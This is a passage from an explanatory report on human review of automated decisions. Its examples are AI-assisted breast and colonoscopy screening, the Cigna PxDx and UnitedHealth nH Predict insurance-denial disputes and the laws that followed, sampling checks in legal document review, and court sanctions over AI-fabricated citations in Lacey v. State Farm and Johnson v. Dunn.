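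Hiding the AI's result until people have decided avoids much of this influence. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each scan and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the software's result. Two or three senior readers then rechecked only the scans that the software would have recalled but people had not, with the suspicious area marked. This arrangement adds readings, so it suits a programme that wants to find more cancers but not one that is short of radiologists.

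### Colonoscopy without the AI

Reviewers also need to keep the skill that lets them disagree with a machine. The best-known evidence that they may lose it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion* lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the two areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps, because both have had randomised trials.

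Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used AI. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

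The researchers suggest that doctors who had got used to the AI became less attentive without it. Critics pointed out that the study was observational, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

The examinations with AI give this objection some support. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below their old unaided rate of 28.4%. Lost skill could explain worse results without the AI, but it doesn't easily explain why results with the AI were below the old rate too. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain both. Three months is also a short time for people with that much practice to lose a skill, although they could lose a habit. The study is weak evidence that AI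 caused the decline, but it is a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly.

Breast radiologists could lose skill through lack of practice. The Commission suggests that each reader read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. If a programme cuts readings by 44% and keeps all its staff, someone who used to read 5,000 a year will read about 2,800. Their remaining scans would include more cancers, which may be better training than a long series of normal ones, but they would also see less of the normal variation they have to recognise when working alone.

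### What made the sorting testable

MASAI's researchers had several advantages that a bank or a software company would often lack. For nearly every woman, tissue samples and a cancer registry eventually showed whether she had cancer. The task hardly changed during the trial, because all the scans came from one make of machine and were scored by one version of the software. Tumours also don't adapt to avoid detection, as a fraudster might.

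The researchers had good reason to trust the score before they relied on it. In earlier studies of past scans, the same version of the AI gave a score of 10 to between 87% and 90% of the cancers found at screening. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000.

A score threshold that works in one place may need adjusting in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software in the British health service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software caught 54.1% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, against 43.7% for the first human reader. But when the researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, the distribution of scores shifted and they had to reset the threshold. In MASAI, too, only 7.2%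 of scans got the top score instead of the expected 10%. A similar shift in a working programme would change how many women get a second reader without anyone deciding to change it. Lång and colleagues plan to keep MASAI's mammograms so they can test each new version of its software against known outcomes.

Once a programme adopts tiering for everyone, it no longer has a control group. It could send a random share of low-risk scans to a second reader, but cancers are so rare in that group that it would learn very little. If a second reader finds 8% more cancers, radiologists would have to reread about 60,000 of the lowest-scoring scans to find one extra cancer. Counting interval cancers by AI score is a much better check, because it covers every woman and needs no radiologist time. But the results take about two years, and if the threshold is faulty, the programme would keep using it in the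 meantime.

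## Health insurance: doctors signing claim denials in batches

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, software decided how many radiologists read each scan, but at least one always did. The American health insurer Cigna also uses software to sort bills for medical tests and treatments for its doctors. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported from internal company records that Cigna's doctors had refused to pay more than 300,000 of these bills in two months of 2022, after spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

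American insurers pay only for care they consider *medically necessary*, which means roughly that the patient's condition justifies it. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Insurers employ doctors called medical directors to do these reviews. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use their own expertise.

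### How PxDx works

Ordinarily, a nurse screens a claim and a medical director then reviews it. Former executives said that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it simpler to pay for cheap tests. That practice changed under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010 to help find savings. His team made a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which Cigna would accept each one. The company called it PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

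A doctor's bill has one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. The insurer's software checks the two codes against a list of accepted pairs and pays the claim if it finds a match. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, who can sign the denial electronically along with dozens of others. Former Cigna doctors said they did this without opening the patient's file. One said signing 50 claims took ten seconds.

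A 2014 decision shows why the short review mattered financially. Cigna had been paying every claim for a test that can detect nerve damage from diabetes, and it decided to add the test to the PxDx list. A company presentation had estimated that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews, at a few hundred dollars each, would have cost more than they saved. Five minutes of a doctor's time would have cost about $17, assuming a rate of $200 an hour, although someone would also have had to obtain the records.

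Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It says the software covers about 50 low-cost services, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. If the other 6% were the 300,000 denials, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months. Patients have already been treated when PxDx checks a claim, so a denial affects payment rather than care. Doctors in Cigna's network are not supposed to bill the patient for a denied claim, and they can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit it. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) added that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its claims.

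Cigna also says that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) repeated this but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Whether PxDx is called AI makes little difference to oversight, because even a simple lookup table can produce denials faster than doctors can review them.

Reserving doctors' time for denials makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient with the bill, while a wrongly paid vitamin D test costs the plan a few hundred dollars. A doctor would also have little to add if coverage depended only on whether two codes matched. Cigna comes close to arguing this in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. Cigna says its medical directors looked at the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim,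 and could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical research.

The codes can leave out relevant facts, though. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor cited van Terheyden's records and still followed the rule, so more time would not have been enough unless the reviewer was also willing to depart from the rule.

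### Half a doctor or a hundred

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The table shows how many doctors it would take to do the same work in two months at other speeds, assuming 40 working days and, as earlier, 360 usable minutes a day.

| Time per denial | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 21 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 104 |
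| 15 minutes | 75,000 | 313 |

Muney told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. The table supports this, and also shows how few doctors the existing system needed. According to the records, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. At 1.2 seconds each, that is one 40-hour week of work spread over two months. The same doctor could have handled 72 claims a day at five minutes each.

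Cigna says that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. At the reported average, a batch of 50 takes one minute. The limit does little to reduce the number of claims a doctor signs in a day if the doctor can sign sixty batches.

If the records are right, this was nominal review. State laws called for a doctor's judgement, but the doctors named on the denials had neither the patients' files nor the time to read them. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's requirement to be objective and flexible. A former Cigna executive recalled that some people at the company had thought the idea might be in a legal grey zone,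 but the legal department approved it.

Medical directors presumably had the authority to refuse a denial, but Cigna sent each of them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. A doctor who signs 60,000 denials a month could easily end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's failures, although the patients who went to court sued the company. A signature given in a second or two is weak evidence that the signer reviewed the decision. The same applies to military targets, which critics allege some armies approve as quickly.

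### The case against Cigna

Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which of their claims could proceed. At this stage, courts assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

The plaintiffs said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed. He read the plan's wording as ruling out an arrangement in which an algorithm makes the decision and a doctor only "pushes the button". He also allowed a claim under a California statute that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary.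 He found that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

The plaintiffs lost on other points. Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatments. Three of the six plaintiffs also could not challenge the use of PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx denials come with a distinctive letter and that these three had never received one. The plaintiffs believed that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the system, but they had no evidence. Patients cannot see how an insurer reached its decision, so it is hard for them to prove that a review was only nominal.

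By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, according to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and only one still had a claim under the California statute. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent everyone affected. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

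In May 2023 a committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents, and ProPublica reported that several state and federal regulators were already examining whether PxDx was legal.

### nH Predict

The parallel case against UnitedHealth concerns a different pressure on reviewers. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict for patients in skilled nursing facilities, where many people recover after a hospital stay. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry's practices, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the program compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

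The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to their average, staff would have had more freedom in individual cases, but they would still have had a reason to agree with the program.

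UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the company says that thousands of current and former employees were involved in ending coverage. If so, it had far more people for the work than Cigna needed for PxDx. The plaintiffs allege, in effect, that those people were not free to disagree with the prediction. Hiring more doctors would not help if managers disciplined them for departing from it.

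The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the program works, how it rewarded staff and what its internal AI Review Board did, but not the source code. It also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

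The plaintiffs' remaining claims are for breach of contract and rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In August 2026 the company was still trying to add a new defence. The plaintiffs argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that it was more than a year late.

Contract claims offer limited protection because an insurer can promise less in next year's documents, but a statute can prevent that. Drozd noted that Californians can no longer get a lower premium by agreeing to let something other than a licensed professional make decisions.

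### Appeals

Cigna points out that patients and their doctors can appeal, so the first decision isn't final. Reviewing only the appealed denials takes far less time. Cigna expected people to appeal about 5% of PxDx denials, or 15,000 of the 300,000. At five minutes each, about five doctors could handle them, compared with 104 for all the denials. But patients then have to spot the wrong decisions themselves, and many who have a good case will decide that a bill of a few hundred dollars isn't worth the trouble. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, said insurers are tempted to "just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal".

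Few people appeal, and those who do often win. In 2021, patients appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials, according to federal data cited by PBS. The table gives three cases where the success rate is also available. The figures for Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to standard Medicare, are for requests to approve care in advance. The figures for nH Predict are the plaintiffs' allegations.

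| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| nH Predict | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% |

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is the source of the claim, now repeated on social media, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". As Potter explains, the figure is the success rate of appeals, so it covers only the denials that someone challenged. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *w* the share of the remaining denials that were also wrong. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong is

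*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*

For Medicare Advantage in 2023, the share of denials that were wrong is 0.096 + 0.88*w*, where *w* is the share of unchallenged denials that were wrong. It could range from 10%, if all the unchallenged denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. For nH Predict the range is wider, from 0.2% to almost 100%.

The true value of *w* is probably lower than the success rate of appeals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But it is unlikely to be zero, since some people are too ill to appeal, don't understand the letter or can't face the paperwork. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the first review was careless. Cigna says its medical directors overturn denials when they receive information showing that the service was necessary, and the first reviewer may not have had that information.

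A regulator could measure *w* by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If about 20% were wrong, a sample of 400 would give an estimate accurate to about four percentage points. Even at half an hour per case, the review would take only 200 hours.

### Laws that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, strengthens the statute at issue in the Cigna case. It prohibits AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity, so PxDx would not be exempt for being "simple sorting technology", as Cigna calls it. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make the decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

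Other states passed related laws in 2025. Texas prohibits the companies that review care for insurers from making denials wholly or partly with an automated system. Maryland prohibits software from replacing a health care provider's role in these decisions. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, addresses batch signing most directly. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

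Federal rules depend on the type of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it, and the decision must consider the individual patient. Guidance from 2024 says that insurers cannot end care in a nursing facility based only on a predicted length of stay, the practice alleged in the nH Predict case. For employer plans, federal rules don't require the insurer to consult a health professional until the patient appeals. State insurance laws generally don't bind employers that fund their own plans, which cover most workers with insurance through their jobs. The law therefore guarantees these workers a clinician's opinion only if they appeal, which few patients do.

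| Rule | Who must review a denial | What the review must include | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Physician or competent professional | Provider's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | Software open to inspection |
| Arizona | Medical director | Individual review, independent judgement | None specified |
| Medicare Advantage | Physician or suitable professional | Patient's individual circumstances | Yearly figures on advance approvals and appeals |
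| Federal rules for employer plans | Health professional, on appeal only | A full and fair review | Names of medical experts consulted |

None of these laws sets a minimum time per denial or a maximum number per doctor. A medical director who signs 3,000 denials a day in California almost certainly breaks the law, since nobody can consider 3,000 medical histories in a day. But a regulator couldn't detect this from the published figures, which give totals for each insurer, not each doctor. Cervical screening laboratories have to record how many slides each person examines and for how many hours, so inspectors can find a breach by simple arithmetic. Insurers could similarly report each medical director's cases and hours, and if ProPublica's account of the monthly scorecards is right, Cigna was already collecting both numbers.

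## Law firms: supervising partners and sampled document review

A lawyer who signs a court filing often vouches for colleagues' work, much as Cigna's medical directors did when they signed denials. But opposing lawyers also see the filing, have a strong reason to look for errors, and can report them to the judge. Lawyers must also search more documents than anyone could read, and courts let them check those searches by sampling. Courts don't accept sampling for the cases cited in a brief, because every case must be real.

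### Leverage

Partners own a law firm and answer to its clients. Associates are salaried lawyers, usually younger, who do much of the research and drafting. For a lawsuit with many documents, the firm may also hire contract reviewers, often lawyers themselves, by the hour and put an associate in charge of them. The partner at the top may never meet the reviewers.

A law firm's *leverage* is its number of associates per partner. In Garicano's hierarchy model, leverage depends on how often juniors need help. *Managerial Leverage Is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2007) examines what limits it in practice, using confidential 1992 census data on thousands of American law offices. In larger markets, lawyers specialised more by field, more of them worked in hierarchies, and partners had more associates.

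Garicano and Hubbard's explanation is that specialists know less about other fields but more about their own, and a firm gets more out of that knowledge if many juniors can draw on it. A partner who handles only patent disputes can help a whole team of associates with difficult patent questions, but only a large market has enough patent disputes to keep the team busy. A small-town lawyer who does wills, divorces and land sales has less expertise in each to share. The evidence comes from comparing different places, which may also differ in other ways. They report further results that count against two rival explanations, unobserved differences in demand and the effects of firm size.

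AI could weaken this limit, because a firm doesn't need a steady supply of patent cases to justify paying for a language model. The partner's reading time would then matter more. Suppose each brief cites 27 authorities and each authority takes five minutes to check. Checking one brief would take two and a quarter hours, so a partner whose eight associates each write one brief a week would need 18 hours a week to check every citation. If AI doubled the associates' output, the partner would need 36 hours, more than the 30 usable hours in a week of five six-hour days.

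### Duties that stay with the senior lawyer

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct, which states adopt with changes. Rule 5.1 covers supervision of other lawyers. North Dakota's version, *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (North Dakota Courts, 2006), requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. A direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the supervised lawyer follows the rules.

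Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for help from people who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals and document-review companies. The American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022) makes a lawyer responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered or knowingly approved it. Partners and direct supervisors are also responsible if they learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" in the rule's title to "assistance", a word that fits software better.

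Both rules require partners to make reasonable efforts, not to guarantee a result. A partner who trained an associate well and set up sensible checks may not have broken either rule, even if the associate files a false citation.

The rule for signing court filings is stricter. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. The Supreme Court has called this the signer's "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A signer can ask someone else to check the citations but is still responsible if that person fails to. Model Rule 5.2 excuses junior lawyers who follow a supervisor's orders, but only if the supervisor reasonably resolved an arguable question of professional duty. This doesn't cover citing a nonexistent case,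 because whether a case exists is not an arguable question.

ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. It requires managers to "establish clear policies" on the firm's use of these tools, as quoted by the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026). The opinion says that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, it sets no minimum. It also lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft, but not for the hours the AI saved, so they have no financial reason to skip the review.

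### Searching half a million documents

In American lawsuits, each side must give the other the relevant documents it requests, a stage called *discovery*. A company may have to search millions of emails. With *technology-assisted review*, lawyers who know the case mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those examples to rank the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. In many versions, the lawyers keep marking the highest-ranked documents, and the software updates the ranking after each batch.

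The lawyers then choose a cut-off. Reviewers usually read the documents above it before the firm hands any over, and the lawyers discard the rest unread. To estimate how much they have missed, the lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents. This is the *elusion test*, and the share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

Suppose the software discards 500,000 documents, and lawyers find six relevant ones in a sample of 1,500. The elusion rate is 6/1,500, or 0.4%, which implies about 2,000 missed documents. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six relevant documents. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, or roughly 730 to 4,300 missed documents.

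At 50 documents an hour, a team of five with six usable hours each would need one day to read the sample and 333 days to read the whole discarded pile.

A low elusion rate doesn't by itself mean that the search went well. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the search found:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ (found + missed)

If the firm found 18,000 relevant documents and missed 2,000, its recall is 90%, with a range of about 81% to 96% because the number missed is estimated from a sample. If it found only 2,000 and missed the same number, its recall is 50%, but its elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) is still 0.4%. Recall is the more useful number, and a lawyer who reports only that 99.6% of the discarded documents were irrelevant leaves it out.

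The estimate also depends on how many of the relevant documents in the sample the reviewers recognise. If they recognise only three-quarters and find six, the sample probably contained eight, and the estimate rises to about 2,700. Missed documents are a real concern here because only one document in 250 is relevant, and people tend to miss targets more often when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

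### What a clean sample proves

If the lawyers find nothing relevant in the sample, some relevant documents may still remain in the pile. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance that *n* randomly chosen documents are all irrelevant is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

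| Documents checked, none relevant | Upper bound on the share missed | Most that could remain in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 |

The bound assumes that the sample is random and that the readers make no mistakes. Tightening the bound tenfold takes ten times as much reading, so sampling quickly becomes laborious when even a few errors are unacceptable.

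Sampling works best when errors are common and have a shared cause. Suppose the software missed 2,000 emails because employees used a code name that the lawyers didn't know. A sample of 1,500 would probably include about six of them. One would be enough to reveal the name, and the lawyers could search for it to recover the rest. They would then need a fresh sample to test the corrected search.

If the pile contains a single email in which an executive admits to fraud, the same sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. The lawyers would have to read 475,000 of the 500,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding it. This email also counts as one miss in the elusion rate, the same as a lunch invitation that mentions the contract. Lawyers therefore need targeted searches for the people and dates that matter most, in addition to the random sample. Re-reading a tenth of negative cervical smears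 is likewise likely to miss a single serious error.

### Comparisons with human reviewers

Courts tolerate some misses in document review partly because people who read everything also miss a lot. In a 2011 study, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared two technology-assisted teams with manual reviewers on five searches from a government-run evaluation. The technology-assisted teams found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, while the manual reviewers found 59%. Those teams were among the strongest in the evaluation, so an ordinary firm might do worse.

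Language models can judge documents from written instructions instead of learning from thousands of labeled examples. The elusion test works the same way for them, because it samples the discarded documents and doesn't depend on how the software sorted them.

How AI products compare with lawyers depends heavily on the task. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published scores for several legal AI products and a group of lawyers. The best product scored 94.8% on answering questions about documents, against 70.1% for the lawyers. On redlining (marking changes to a contract), the lawyers scored 79.7% and the best product 65.0%. Neither task is a search for relevant documents, so the scores can't replace an elusion test. The products tested are also nearly two years old.

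Newer models make errors that are harder to spot. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes recent tests that Harvey, a legal AI company, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A reviewer who checked only whether the cited cases existed would miss all of these errors.

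### What the other side gets to see

Federal rules set no maximum elusion rate, and judges have generally let the party that holds the documents choose how to search them. Rule 26(g) still requires a lawyer to sign the responses to discovery requests after a reasonable inquiry. What the opponent learns about the search depends mostly on what the parties negotiate or the judge orders.

In 2012 the magistrate judge Andrew Peck approved technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the first such approval by a federal court. The defendant had agreed to let the other side see the documents it used to train the review software, except those protected by legal privilege. Some parties refuse to do this because the training set includes irrelevant documents that the opponent would otherwise have no right to see.

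A 2018 order in lawsuits over the price of chicken required a final sample of about 3,000 documents, made up of 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the case had to judge them all without knowing which group each came from, and the other side received the results. This is a better test than an elusion test, which covers only discarded documents. The lawyer sees plenty of relevant documents, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect, and can't simply agree with the software. The test also measures the reviewers' mistakes.

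### Citations have to be right every time

A brief cites earlier court decisions to show that the law supports its argument. Language models sometimes invent these decisions or quotations from real ones. If each citation has a 99% chance of being correct, a brief with 27 citations has a 24% chance of containing at least one error.

Spot checks help only if the brief has many errors. If nine of 27 citations are wrong, checking three at random has a 72% chance of exposing at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance is 11%. A supervisor can use a spot check to find out whether an associate skipped the work, but not to certify the brief.

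The best count of court decisions about such material comes from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It listed 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, plus some in which AI use was only alleged (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Many of the cases ended in a warning rather than a sanction.

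The number of cases appears to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of only 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, more than 200 older cases came to light after that, and the same may happen with cases from this autumn.

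Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right that they are a small share of all filings, but nobody knows how many false citations opponents and judges have missed.

### Lacey v. State Farm: the firms pay

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two firms jointly represented a client in an insurance dispute. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who put the material into a brief. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know the material came from AI and didn't ask, and nobody at either firm checked the citations.

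About nine of the 27 citations in the brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist, according to the order from the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence, found the brief persuasive until he looked up the cases. When he emailed the lawyers about two he couldn't find, they removed those two and sent the brief back with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it.

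Wilner threw out the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them. He called the episode a "collective debacle", accepted the lawyers' apologies as sincere and did not punish any of them individually. The client had done nothing wrong, but she lost that part of the dispute because Wilner refused her the documents she was seeking.

Wilner's decision to hold the firms responsible fits the facts, because each group could have assumed that the other had checked the citations, and the firms were in the best position to decide who should check them. But a firm can pay its share of the $31,100 without anyone there changing how they work.

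### Johnson v. Dunn: the lawyers pay

Two months later, a federal judge in Alabama did almost the opposite in *Johnson v. Dunn*. The firm Butler Snow, defending a former head of the state's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit, filed two motions containing a total of five false citations from ChatGPT. The prisoner's lawyers discovered them.

The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) describes how a supervising partner introduced errors into two motions by adding citations without checking them. A more junior lawyer, with the rank of "of counsel", had drafted the motions and sent them to his supervisors. He checked the partner's changes only for typing and grammar mistakes, because he didn't normally check citations that a supervisor had added. The head of the practice group didn't read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday night and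 approved it within about fifteen minutes, partly because the partner had already reviewed it.

| Person or firm | Part in the filings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Added the ChatGPT citations without checking them | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar |
| Of counsel | Drafted, signed and filed both motions | Same |
| Practice group leader | Skimmed one motion and let colleagues put his name on both | Same |
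| Associate | Received copies of the drafts but did no work on them | Released |
| Lawyer outside the case | Knew nothing; a colleague had listed her by mistake | Released |
| Butler Snow | Had warned its lawyers and restricted the use of ChatGPT | Released |

Judge Anna Manasco also ordered the three lawyers to give a copy of her decision to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every case they were handling. She thought smaller penalties had failed, writing that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite."

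Manasco released the firm because she judged it on its own conduct, and it had been warning its lawyers about AI since June 2023. The firm may also have benefited because Rule 11, which normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, doesn't apply to discovery motions like these two. She therefore used the court's inherent power, which required her to find bad faith or its equivalent.

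Butler Snow's policy required lawyers to get permission to use ChatGPT for research and to check the results fully, but nothing in the filing process made anyone confirm that they had done so. The firm later promised to check every citation before filing. It was enough for Manasco that the policy showed the firm had tried to prevent the problem, but the false citations had still got past three lawyers.

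The three lawyers could have reviewed the motions properly, because they had research databases, the authority to change the motions and enough time to look up five cases. They were therefore not in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Each of them left the checking to someone else, which was easier with four names on each motion than with one.

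Lack of time was not the problem either. Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the filings the lawyers had made since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. A team of 28 checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated ones. At five minutes each, checking that many citations takes about 200 hours, or less than two hours a week over the two years the filings covered. Sampling would have been a poor substitute, because a random check of one citation in ten would have had a 59% chance of missing all five false ones.

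Some lawyers think such penalties go too far. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?*, by a retired judge, uses the case to argue for a consistent framework that protects the courts without overreacting. Consistency would help, since the courts in *Lacey* and *Johnson* punished different parts of the chain for similar failures to check. But Manasco's penalties also give each signer a reason to check, which a bill paid by the firm may not do.

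### Supervisors and signers since then

Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang fined a California lawyer after another lawyer at the same firm filed AI-fabricated citations. The fine was mainly for poor supervision, which is still unusual. According to EDRM's *Supervisory Duties vis-à-vis “Hallucinated” Citations* (2026), Kang wrote in the case, *Hill v. Workday*, that a supervising lawyer should at least read and understand every pleading and check its citations.

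Kang's rule is much more demanding than reasonable effort. It would also cap leverage, because at two and a quarter hours per brief, a partner who did nothing else could supervise only about 13 briefs a week. A less demanding rule would require one named person to check every citation and the supervisor to confirm that they had done it. Kang's rule protects better against a careless checker, but its two checkers can each rely on the other, as the lawyers in *Johnson* did.

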